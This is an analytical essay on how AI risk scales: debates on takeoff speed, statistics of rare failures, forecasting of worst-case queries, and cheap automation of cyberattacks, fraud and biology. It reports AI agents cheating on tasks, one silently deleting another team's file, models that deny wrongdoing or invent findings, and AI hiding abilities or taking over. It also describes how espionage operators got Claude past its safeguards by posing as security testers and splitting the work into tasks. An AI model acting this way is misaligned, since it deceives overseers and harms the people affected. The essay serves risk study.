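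A small improvement in an AI agent can reverse a programmer's decision about whether to use it. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes, checking an agent's attempt takes 20, and the programmer does the whole task by hand whenever the attempt fails. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time raises the average to 62 minutes, so a sensible programmer won't use it. One that succeeds 40% of the time lowers the average to 56, so a sensible programmer will.

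Such reversals may still look gradual across a whole economy, because different tasks and companies reach the threshold at different times. A sudden change is more likely when many organisations reach it at the same time, for example because they all use the same model and its price falls.

People who use these examples to argue about catastrophe usually have in mind a combination of abilities, such as persuasion, designing viruses and AI research. They concede that the abilities may arrive at different times, which would let researchers study some of them before a model had them all. But they also point out that if the ability to do AI research came late, for example, the other abilities would have had longer to improve, and the model that combined them could be more dangerous.

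Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that campaigns to stop the development of superhuman AI, defends a similar view in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book in the title was published in 2025 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI. Bensinger argues that reliably forecasting test scores doesn't help much if nobody knows which score indicates a dangerous ability. He imagines a ruler who feels safe because his general receives only one new soldier a day. Even if the army grows slowly, tests on the general while he is too weak to stage a coup are a poor guide to what he will do once he is strong enough.

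The philosopher William MacAskill disagrees about the value of gradual progress. In a review of the book, which Bensinger quotes, he argues that the crucial period runs from roughly human-level AI to systems far beyond it. During that period, people could use large amounts of AI labour to help make the next generation safe, and would learn much more about what the first superhuman systems will be like. Each generation would help to control a slightly stronger one, so nobody would have to control a vastly superior system without preparation.

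MacAskill, however, does not think that smooth progress makes AI safe. In a reply to Bensinger, he put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 10%, depending on the exact definition, and said that having the option to slow AI development will be extremely valuable. He expects that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at the current rate could happen in one year. He thinks gradual progress gives people a better chance to prevent a disaster, but they still have to use that chance, and those who argue that predictable progress is safe assume that they will.

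### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the speed of takeoff

This disagreement continues an older one about "takeoff", the period in which AI would go from modest effects on the world to transforming it. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff will probably be gradual. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will usually build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would itself change the world.

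Christiano proposed a test for gradual takeoff, which is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the time of the debate, it was doubling about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a passage-by-passage discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI will have had predecessors, but denied that they must have had a similar effect on the world. He argued that chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon, and that no earlier cryptocurrency had both most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He expected economic growth to stay ordinary until the end, partly because regulation would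 keep weaker systems such as self-driving cars from spreading, and partly because a capable AI might hide its abilities until it could act on them.

Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements early, leaving less room for large jumps in ability later.

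They also disagreed about AI that improves AI. Christiano expected AI to be mediocre at this before it became great at it, so progress would speed up gradually. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny difference can decide the outcome. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the reaction almost dies out after 10,000 generations, but if each is 1.001 times as large, it grows about 22,000-fold. Alexander doubted the comparison because neutrons escape or get absorbed, while discoveries don't disappear in the same way. In his view, any AI that can keep improving itself is therefore already above the threshold for growth in some sense.

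The two men struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, since both expected steady growth in the near term. They eventually bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky giving slightly higher odds of an early win than Christiano did. Christiano said in 2022 that losing might raise his estimate of a fast takeoff to 50%, and Bensinger reports that he lost. Alexander had suggested that such a result should shift opinion only a little. That seems right, because the bet tested a forecast about one ability, which could arrive surprisingly early even if AI's effects on the economy were gradual. World output has not yet doubled in four years, let alone in one, so Christiano's proposed test remains open.

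### Learning from weaker systems

The main argument that gradual progress is safer is that it lets people make mistakes while mistakes are still survivable. Alexander explains that in a gradual takeoff, researchers could test systems slightly below human level, see how they behave and persuade governments to prepare. In an abrupt takeoff, they would need a working safety method before they had a realistic system to test it on. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes this case at length and argues that it is stronger than many people in AI safety assume.

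In *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier argued that the book's case for doom relies on a fast takeoff, because continuous progress would give people more than one attempt. Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, disputed this in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Another review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of the three.

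When AI causes harm through known capabilities, how much people can learn from it depends on the evidence it leaves. A self-driving car that hits someone leaves a wreck, a date and a company to question, but a slow loss of human skill across thousands of offices may include no single event that prompts an investigation. People also have to act on what they learn. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky gave the example of COVID-19, which came in fairly predictable waves. He complained that rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had mostly secured their own supply.

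Gradual progress can also be fast. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that "slow takeoff" usually means smooth takeoff, and suggests that a smooth takeoff might well reach powerful AI sooner than an abrupt one would. Institutions that need several years to pass a law might then have less time to adapt than they would before a later, abrupt takeoff.

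Alexander quotes a commenter, Raemon, who found Christiano's world potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's. In a smooth takeoff, Raemon argued, AI would keep changing the world while people were still carrying out their plans for it. Raemon also thought that "dumb, boring ML [machine learning] systems run amok could kill everyone" before any superhuman AI could.

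## Rare failures multiplied by heavy use

Two formulas show how a fault can be too rare to turn up in testing and still appear a thousand times a day. Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p and people use it n times. The expected number of failures is np. If the uses are independent (one failure makes another neither more nor less likely), the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

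For a fault that occurs once in a million uses, the formulas give these results:

| Number of uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% |

If a fault occurs once in a million queries, a developer who tries 10,000 queries before release has a 99% chance of missing it. At a billion queries a day, that fault will occur about 1,000 times a day.

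Only the second formula requires the uses to be independent. An average of 1,000 failures a day could also mean a million failures on one day in a thousand and none on the others. AI agents that share their work can fail in clusters like this. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of other agents.

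### What clean tests can rule out

When tests find no failures, the developer still needs to know how high the failure rate could be. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, under which the failure rate p is probably below 3/n after n clean tests. This limit is approximately the value of p at which n clean tests in a row would happen only 5% of the time. That value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and when p is small, the solution is very close to 3/n.

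So after 10,000 clean tests, we can only be 95% confident that p is below about 3 in 10,000. At a billion uses a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 300,000 failures a day. It takes three million clean tests to lower the limit to one in a million, and three billion to lower it to one in a billion. Three billion is more than the number of messages people sent ChatGPT on a typical day in mid-2025, by UNU's figure.

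The rule works only if testers can recognise failures, which is hard when failures are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a real case, and a detector flags 99% of real cases and 1% of other messages. In a million messages, it would flag 99 of the 100 real cases and about 10,000 other messages. A reviewer would have to read about 100 flagged messages to find each real case.

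People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular replies to distressed users were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Forecasting failures that no test has found

The rule of three uses only the fact that no test failed. Jones and colleagues developed a method that gets more information from each test query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might produce a refusal 9,999 times and harmful instructions once. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it makes the model produce a specified behaviour. Testers can estimate this probability by collecting many replies to the same query. If they are looking for one exact sentence, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

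The advantage is similar to that of partial credit in Schaeffer's experiments. A query that has never produced a harmful reply may still have a measurable chance of doing so, and that chance is much higher for some queries than for others.

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three kinds of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. If the queries are attacks on the model, it shows how well the best attack works.
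- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. If one query in 20,000 produces the behaviour more than half the time, the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.5 is one in 20,000.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once when the model answers each of n queries once. The formula is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is one query's elicitation probability.

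Aggregate risk can be high even if the risk from each query is tiny. If each of a million queries independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

All three often depend heavily on the few most dangerous queries, and a small test may not include any of those. The method therefore estimates them by extrapolation:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
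2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to a share of one in n, where n is the number of queries expected after release.
5. Convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which gives a nearly straight line on this plot. They justify this choice partly by analogy with the smooth curves that researchers see when they train larger models, so the accuracy of their forecasts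 is better evidence for it.

An example with invented numbers shows what such a line implies. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The line then gives:

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
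| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

The score rises by the same amount in every row. A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failures, but could still forecast that a million queries would include one that causes a failure about 7% of the time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, all meant to draw out a particular piece of harmful information. They measured elicitation probabilities for four Anthropic models, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in samples of 10,000 to 90,000.

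The new method's average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores (a log-normal model of the probabilities), had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer think a model is safer than it is.

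The forecasts are more useful than an average error of a factor of 50 suggests, because that average includes forecasts from as few as 100 queries, and a few very large errors can raise it a lot. When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to decide whether a risk is just above or below an acceptable limit.

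The new method had a much larger advantage in forecasting how often a behaviour occurs. Its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method's were wrong by a factor of thousands. The bell curve depends mostly on typical queries, so a small error in its shape causes a huge error at the extreme.

The method also worked on queries that were not attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model an ordinary job, such as assisting with sales or medicine. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. The method's forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, a model may answer multiple-choice questions differently from how it acts in real work.

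All of these forecasts assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because Jones and colleagues drew both samples from the same pool. After release, the queries change as users find new uses for a model and attackers change their approach when one fails. A developer can reduce the problem by testing on recent conversations, but those can't include an attack that nobody has invented yet.

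The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking this would require generating and measuring all billion queries.

### People in crisis

A tiny percentage of ChatGPT's users can be a large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025). The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT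 sees one million users in mental distress* reports that this comes to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

By September 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If the percentages stayed the same, that would mean 840,000 and 1.8 million users. These figures are only rough guides, because OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

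They are also counts of people in distress, not of AI failures. Many of these people would have been in distress even without ChatGPT, and some may have got help from it. Estimating the failures also requires knowing how often the model replies badly. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. But it chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the other 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

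Even a much lower rate would produce many bad replies. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At the mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, that is 1.25 million a day. If the model answered only 1% of them badly, it would give 12,500 bad replies a day to people who might be at risk of suicide.

### Agents that cheat

Failures are much more common when AI agents do long tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat, meaning they take a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. In one,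 an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

If a company gave agents 10,000 such tasks a day, it could expect 80 cases of cheating from the best of these models and 6,280 from the worst. Even with the best model, the chance of at least one case in 100 tasks would be 55%.

A company's real rate could be very different, because cheating depends heavily on the task and the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on a cybersecurity test and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, another cybersecurity test. Explicit warnings and a list of forbidden actions reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the prompts made cheating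 more common in four models.

CyberScoop reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found no relationship between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, but that the problem could get worse even if the rate stayed the same. At the same rate, twice as many tasks would mean twice as many cases of cheating.

### When many failures become a catastrophe

A large number of failures is not necessarily a catastrophe. For harms that add up, the total is np times the average harm per failure. A thousand failures a day is 365,000 a year. If each cost £100 to fix, the total would be £36.5 million, less than half of what the WannaCry attack cost the National Health Service. If one failure in a thousand led to a death, 365 people would die each year. That would be a scandal and a good reason to withdraw the product, but at that rate, killing a million people in a year would take 2.7 million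 failures a day.

Most reported failures are also much milder than that. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users of misbehaving AI agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as causing either no real damage or a loss the user could recover from. It rated 121, or 3.4%, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people probably post about bad failures more often than trivial ones, so the true share of severe cases may well be lower.

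It is therefore hard to get to a catastrophe just by adding up independent failures of this kind. They would have to be far more common or more harmful than these examples, and people would have to let them continue for a long time. (Small harms might also weaken a society in ways that a simple total leaves out.)

Some harms are catastrophic even if they happen only once. If one person uses an AI's help to release a deadly pathogen, it makes little difference that the model refused everyone else. The important figure is then the chance of at least one disaster, and n counts only the attempts by people who would carry out the attack.

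Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 such attempts a year, 1% of them get useful help from a model, and one in 10,000 of those leads to mass death. Each attempt then has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in catastrophe, and the combined risk is about 1% a year, or 26% over 30 years. Ten times as many attempts would raise the annual risk to 9.5%. The one-in-10,000 figure matters just as much as the model's failure rate, and it depends mostly on people's skill, materials and luck.

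Attackers can also try again. On Gray Swan's test of requests for help with biological weapons, a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 6.2% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts on Astra or 11 on Neon.

In practice, some people would fail every time, and a developer might ban someone who kept trying. In Gray Swan's public contests, 4,508 contestants made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. If everyone had made that many attempts with the same chance of success, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 did. Some contestants probably gave up early, but skill is likely to explain part of the difference too. An average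 success rate can therefore overstate the danger from a typical person and understate the danger from an expert. Someone who gets past a safeguard would also still have to complete other steps to make a weapon.

### Finding and fixing faults in use

Heavy use also exposes faults sooner. Suppose users report one failure in 100, and a developer starts work on a fault after 50 reports. The developer will act after about 5,000 failures, however many people use the system. If the fault occurs once in a million uses, that takes five days at a billion uses a day and 500 days at ten million. But heavier use also means more failures during the repair. If the repair takes two weeks, the system with a billion daily uses will fail another 14,000 times, compared with 140 for the system with ten million.

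OpenAI's work on mental health is a good example of how a developer can reduce rare failures. The company used real conversations to measure the problem and worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve the model's replies. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania, self-harm and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. ChatGPT's weekly users then grew by half in less than a year. If the 65% reduction lasted and the first group of conversations grew in proportion to users, the number of unsatisfactory replies in that group would still have fallen by almost half.

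Detection can take much longer when users don't notice failures. If they reported one failure in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the busy system would fail 500,000 times before the developer had 50 reports. Asking the model may not reveal the failures either. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that most models would not admit wrongdoing when the AI Security Institute's testers asked them.

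Fixing a model also doesn't fix the work it has already done. If a coding agent has put the same security flaw into thousands of programs, someone still has to repair each one. And if people have downloaded a model to run on their own computers, the developer can't make them replace it.

Waiting for reports of failures can't prevent a harm that takes only one failure. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring the highest elicitation probabilities while a model is in use, so they could see a dangerous reply becoming likely before the model gives one. This would work best if the risk grew gradually as more people sent similar queries, but a new kind of attack might work the first time someone tried it.

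## Cheap automation of skills people already have

The methods for many attacks are in textbooks and free software, and thousands of people have the skill to use them. These attacks are still rare compared with the number of possible victims, because skilled people are scarce, expensive and slow, and most of them have honest jobs. If AI did the same work for much less money, the number of attacks could rise sharply, even if no attack was better than the ones people already carry out.

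### Attempts, success and damage

The total harm from one type of attack is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the average damage when one does. If money is what limits the attackers, the number of attempts is their budget B divided by the cost c of each attempt. The harm is then

H = (B/c) × p × D

where p is the chance of success and D is the average damage. The formula has no term for peak skill, meaning the hardest attack that anyone could carry out. If c falls to a hundredth of its old value and nothing else changes, the harm rises a hundredfold.

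In practice, other things would change too. These invented cases all assume a budget of £1 million:

| Invented case | Cost per attempt | Attempts | Chance of success | Damage per success | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | £10,000 | 100 | 5% | £200,000 | £1 million |
| Automation of equal quality | £100 | 10,000 | 5% | £200,000 | £100 million |
| Worse attacks on smaller victims | £100 | 10,000 | 0.5% | £50,000 | £2.5 million |
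| The same, against better defences | £100 | 10,000 | 0.05% | £50,000 | £250,000 |

In the third case, the automated attacks succeed a tenth as often and each does a quarter of the damage, but together they still cause two and a half times as much damage as skilled people did. In the last case, defenders more than offset the fall in cost.

Cheaper attempts also make smaller targets worth attacking. A criminal who spends £10,000 on an attempt with a 5% chance of success must steal more than £200,000 per success to make a profit. If an attempt costs £100 and has a 0.5% chance of success, the threshold is £20,000, so a dental practice or a small charity could become a target. Such organisations were safe because skilled criminals didn't bother with them, not because of their defences.

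The model fails when something other than cost limits the attackers. A gang also has to collect and launder the money, and a spy agency needs people who can make use of what it steals. If those jobs still need people, cheaper break-ins may just create a backlog.

### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

The best-documented case so far is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

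The operators got around Claude's training by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours on a stage that required only two to ten minutes of a human operator's time.

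The group relied overwhelmingly on free, standard security tools, and its own programming mostly connected those tools to the model. A competent human team could already do each part of the work. The campaign therefore passes the strong form of the membership test, because people have already seen the ability it needed in use.

Anthropic estimated that humans contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort in the attacks. If the operators' time was the limit, each of them could run five to ten times as many attacks as before. Running a hundred times as many would require cutting the human share to 1%, so this case does not show a hundredfold fall in cost.

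Claude's mistakes made that harder. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Better models should reduce that obstacle, though, and the report describes models from 2025.

Several other facts limit what we can conclude from this case. The account comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used and which could see only what happened on its own system. If a "handful" means four or five, about 15% of the attempts worked, but there is no comparable figure for the same group working by hand. The group was also well funded and professional. Anthropic thinks less experienced groups might now be able to do the same, but this campaign did not test that prediction.

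Anthropic stopped the operation after the sustained activity triggered its detection systems. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations. It could do this only because the model was running on Anthropic's own computers.

### Old software on idle machines

Two mathematical records from September 2026 are a clearer example of cheaply automated skill, because anyone can check the results. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on how hard it is to factor a very large number, which means finding the two primes that multiply to produce it. In the 1990s, the company behind RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The largest anyone had publicly factored had 829 bits, a record set in 2020.

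On September 3, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit number RSA-260. kjfriedo explains in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that Lu used a known algorithm and existing open-source software. Cognition's Devin agents helped move the heaviest calculations onto graphics processors (GPUs), tune the settings and organise the work. The full calculation used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth an estimated $414,000. Lu reported that the most expensive stage cost about a tenth as much as it would have with the best previously known public method.

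Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, who works at Anthropic, published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). He had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that it ran on idle machines.

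Neither record required a new discovery. The software and algorithm were free, but adapting them to new hardware takes people who understand both the mathematics and the machines, and apparently few of them had thought it worth their time. It is unclear how much work the agents saved, because nobody ran the same project without them. Scientific American initially reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, before he published his technical account.

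The practical danger is confined to old systems. Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs. The much more common 2048-bit keys are still far out of reach of this method, because the difficulty rises steeply with key length. In November, AI agents went beyond adapting old software. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys and cut the cost of forging signatures made with them.

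### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Security researchers use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. They record publicly known flaws in a shared list of entries called CVEs. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). A separate count was 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that searching with AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing".

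VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%. On these counts, that is about 670 flaws for 2025 and 1,400 for 2026, so the number of exploited flaws doubles along with the total.

Google's researchers also found an increase, though they count far fewer cases. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about two-thirds higher than for 2025. Over the same eight months, the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 to 10,740.

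Google's researchers attributed the increase to attackers rapidly turning dangerous flaws into working attacks. It did not come from a surge in flaws that only attackers knew about. The researchers also found that attackers were getting better at using AI to study published fixes. A fix reveals what was wrong with the old version, and anyone who has not installed it is still vulnerable. If a hospital takes 35 days to install updates and attackers need 30 days to make use of a fix, the hospital is exposed for five days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the hospital is exposed for 30 days, six times as long, even though its staff install updates as quickly as before.

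AI can find security flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. A company can search thousands of programs at once by paying for more computing power, but somebody who knows the program has to confirm each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Users then have to install the fix before they are safe. If a project gets 100 reports a month and its maintainers can deal with 60, the backlog grows by 40 a month, however good the reports are. False alarms also take up the maintainers' time.

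The clearest example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could secure their software first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review of the results by VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so about 4% had a fix. That share could rise, since some of the rest may be recent reports that maintainers had not yet had time to address.

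An organisation with enough engineers can fix flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). But much of the world's software relies on small projects, some of them run by volunteers. Banks and hospitals may use these projects' software without paying for repairs.

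### Why defenders may still gain

Despite the backlog, it is far from clear that attackers are winning. In July 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was, for now, helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They have the source code and can test a program before anyone uses it. Each fix protects every user who installs it, and an attacker who spent months preparing to exploit that flaw has to start again. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, defenders could eventually find most of them with cheap automated searches.

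How much automated searching for software flaws helps attackers depends on how many flaws remain unfixed. Suppose defenders have fixed 90% of a program's flaws, every user has installed the fixes, and attackers find flaws at random. An attacker who finds one of the original flaws has a 10% chance that it still works. An attacker whose AI finds ten has a 65% chance that at least one still works. If defenders fix 99% of the flaws, that 65% falls to just under 10%. Defenders could therefore gain a large advantage by fixing nearly all the flaws, but new code brings new flaws, so they may never get to that point.

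Defenders can also ignore most of the list, because if attackers use only 1.4% of flaws, about 14 in every 1,000 need urgent attention. Nobody knows in advance exactly which 14, but *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends choosing by evidence of exploitation, how exposed a system is and how much the business depends on it, instead of by severity scores alone.

These counts of flaws are a poor measure of harm, because one flaw in a system that runs hospitals could lead to more damage than thousands in video games. None of the evidence here shows catastrophic damage, either. For that, attackers would have to disable essential services in many places for long enough that very large numbers of people died. More attempts make such an attack more likely, but they don't show that it is possible.

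### How fast the skill gets cheaper

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost falls 100-fold in about 22 months. Some prices have fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

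Only the AI's share of the cost falls this fast. Suppose that an attack costs £10,000, of which £2,000 pays for people and £8,000 for computing. If the price of computing fell 13-fold each year, the computing would cost about £47 after two years, but the whole attack would still cost more than £2,000. Further price falls would then save little, and the next large saving would have to come from a model that needs less human supervision.

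Attackers also need access to the model. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious activity and close accounts, as Anthropic did in 2025. It can't do any of this when people download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

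That gap roughly limits how long staged access can protect anyone. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, downloadable models would match its skill around October or November 2026, although a model ahead of the trend might take longer to match. By June, Anthropic had released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A company like Microsoft can make thousands of repairs in six or seven months, but that is very little time for a water company that replaces its control systems every 20 years.

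### Fraud and persuasion

The same model applies to fraud, and one experiment measured two of its terms. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked on a link. Personalised emails that AI had researched and written by itself got 54% of recipients to click, the same rate as those by human experts, and cost far less to produce. An ordinary mass email got 12%. The groups were small, with about 25 people in each, and clicking on a link is only the first step in a fraud.

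There is much less evidence about how much fraud AI causes in the real world. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or serious they are. They also report that AI-written content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. As with fraud, this supports the claim that AI lowers the price of persuasion more than the claim that it has superhuman skill.

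### Biology

Biological weapons fit the model less well. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, so making attempts take less effort would not lead to many more of them. AI is dangerous here because it could raise the chance of success for the few who do, by giving novices some of the skill that trained biologists already have.

AI helps novices a great deal with written biology work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, compared novices with language models to novices with only the internet. Both groups worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate. Four of the sets also had scores from experts using only the internet, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. Most participants said the models' safeguards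 gave them little trouble.

The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. The novices were evidently not getting everything they could from the models, so a more experienced user, or a model that needs less prompting, might do better.

In a real laboratory, the advantage almost disappeared. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with only the internet. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted a series of hands-on tasks modelled on work with viruses. About four people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence, compared with about five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily have produced.

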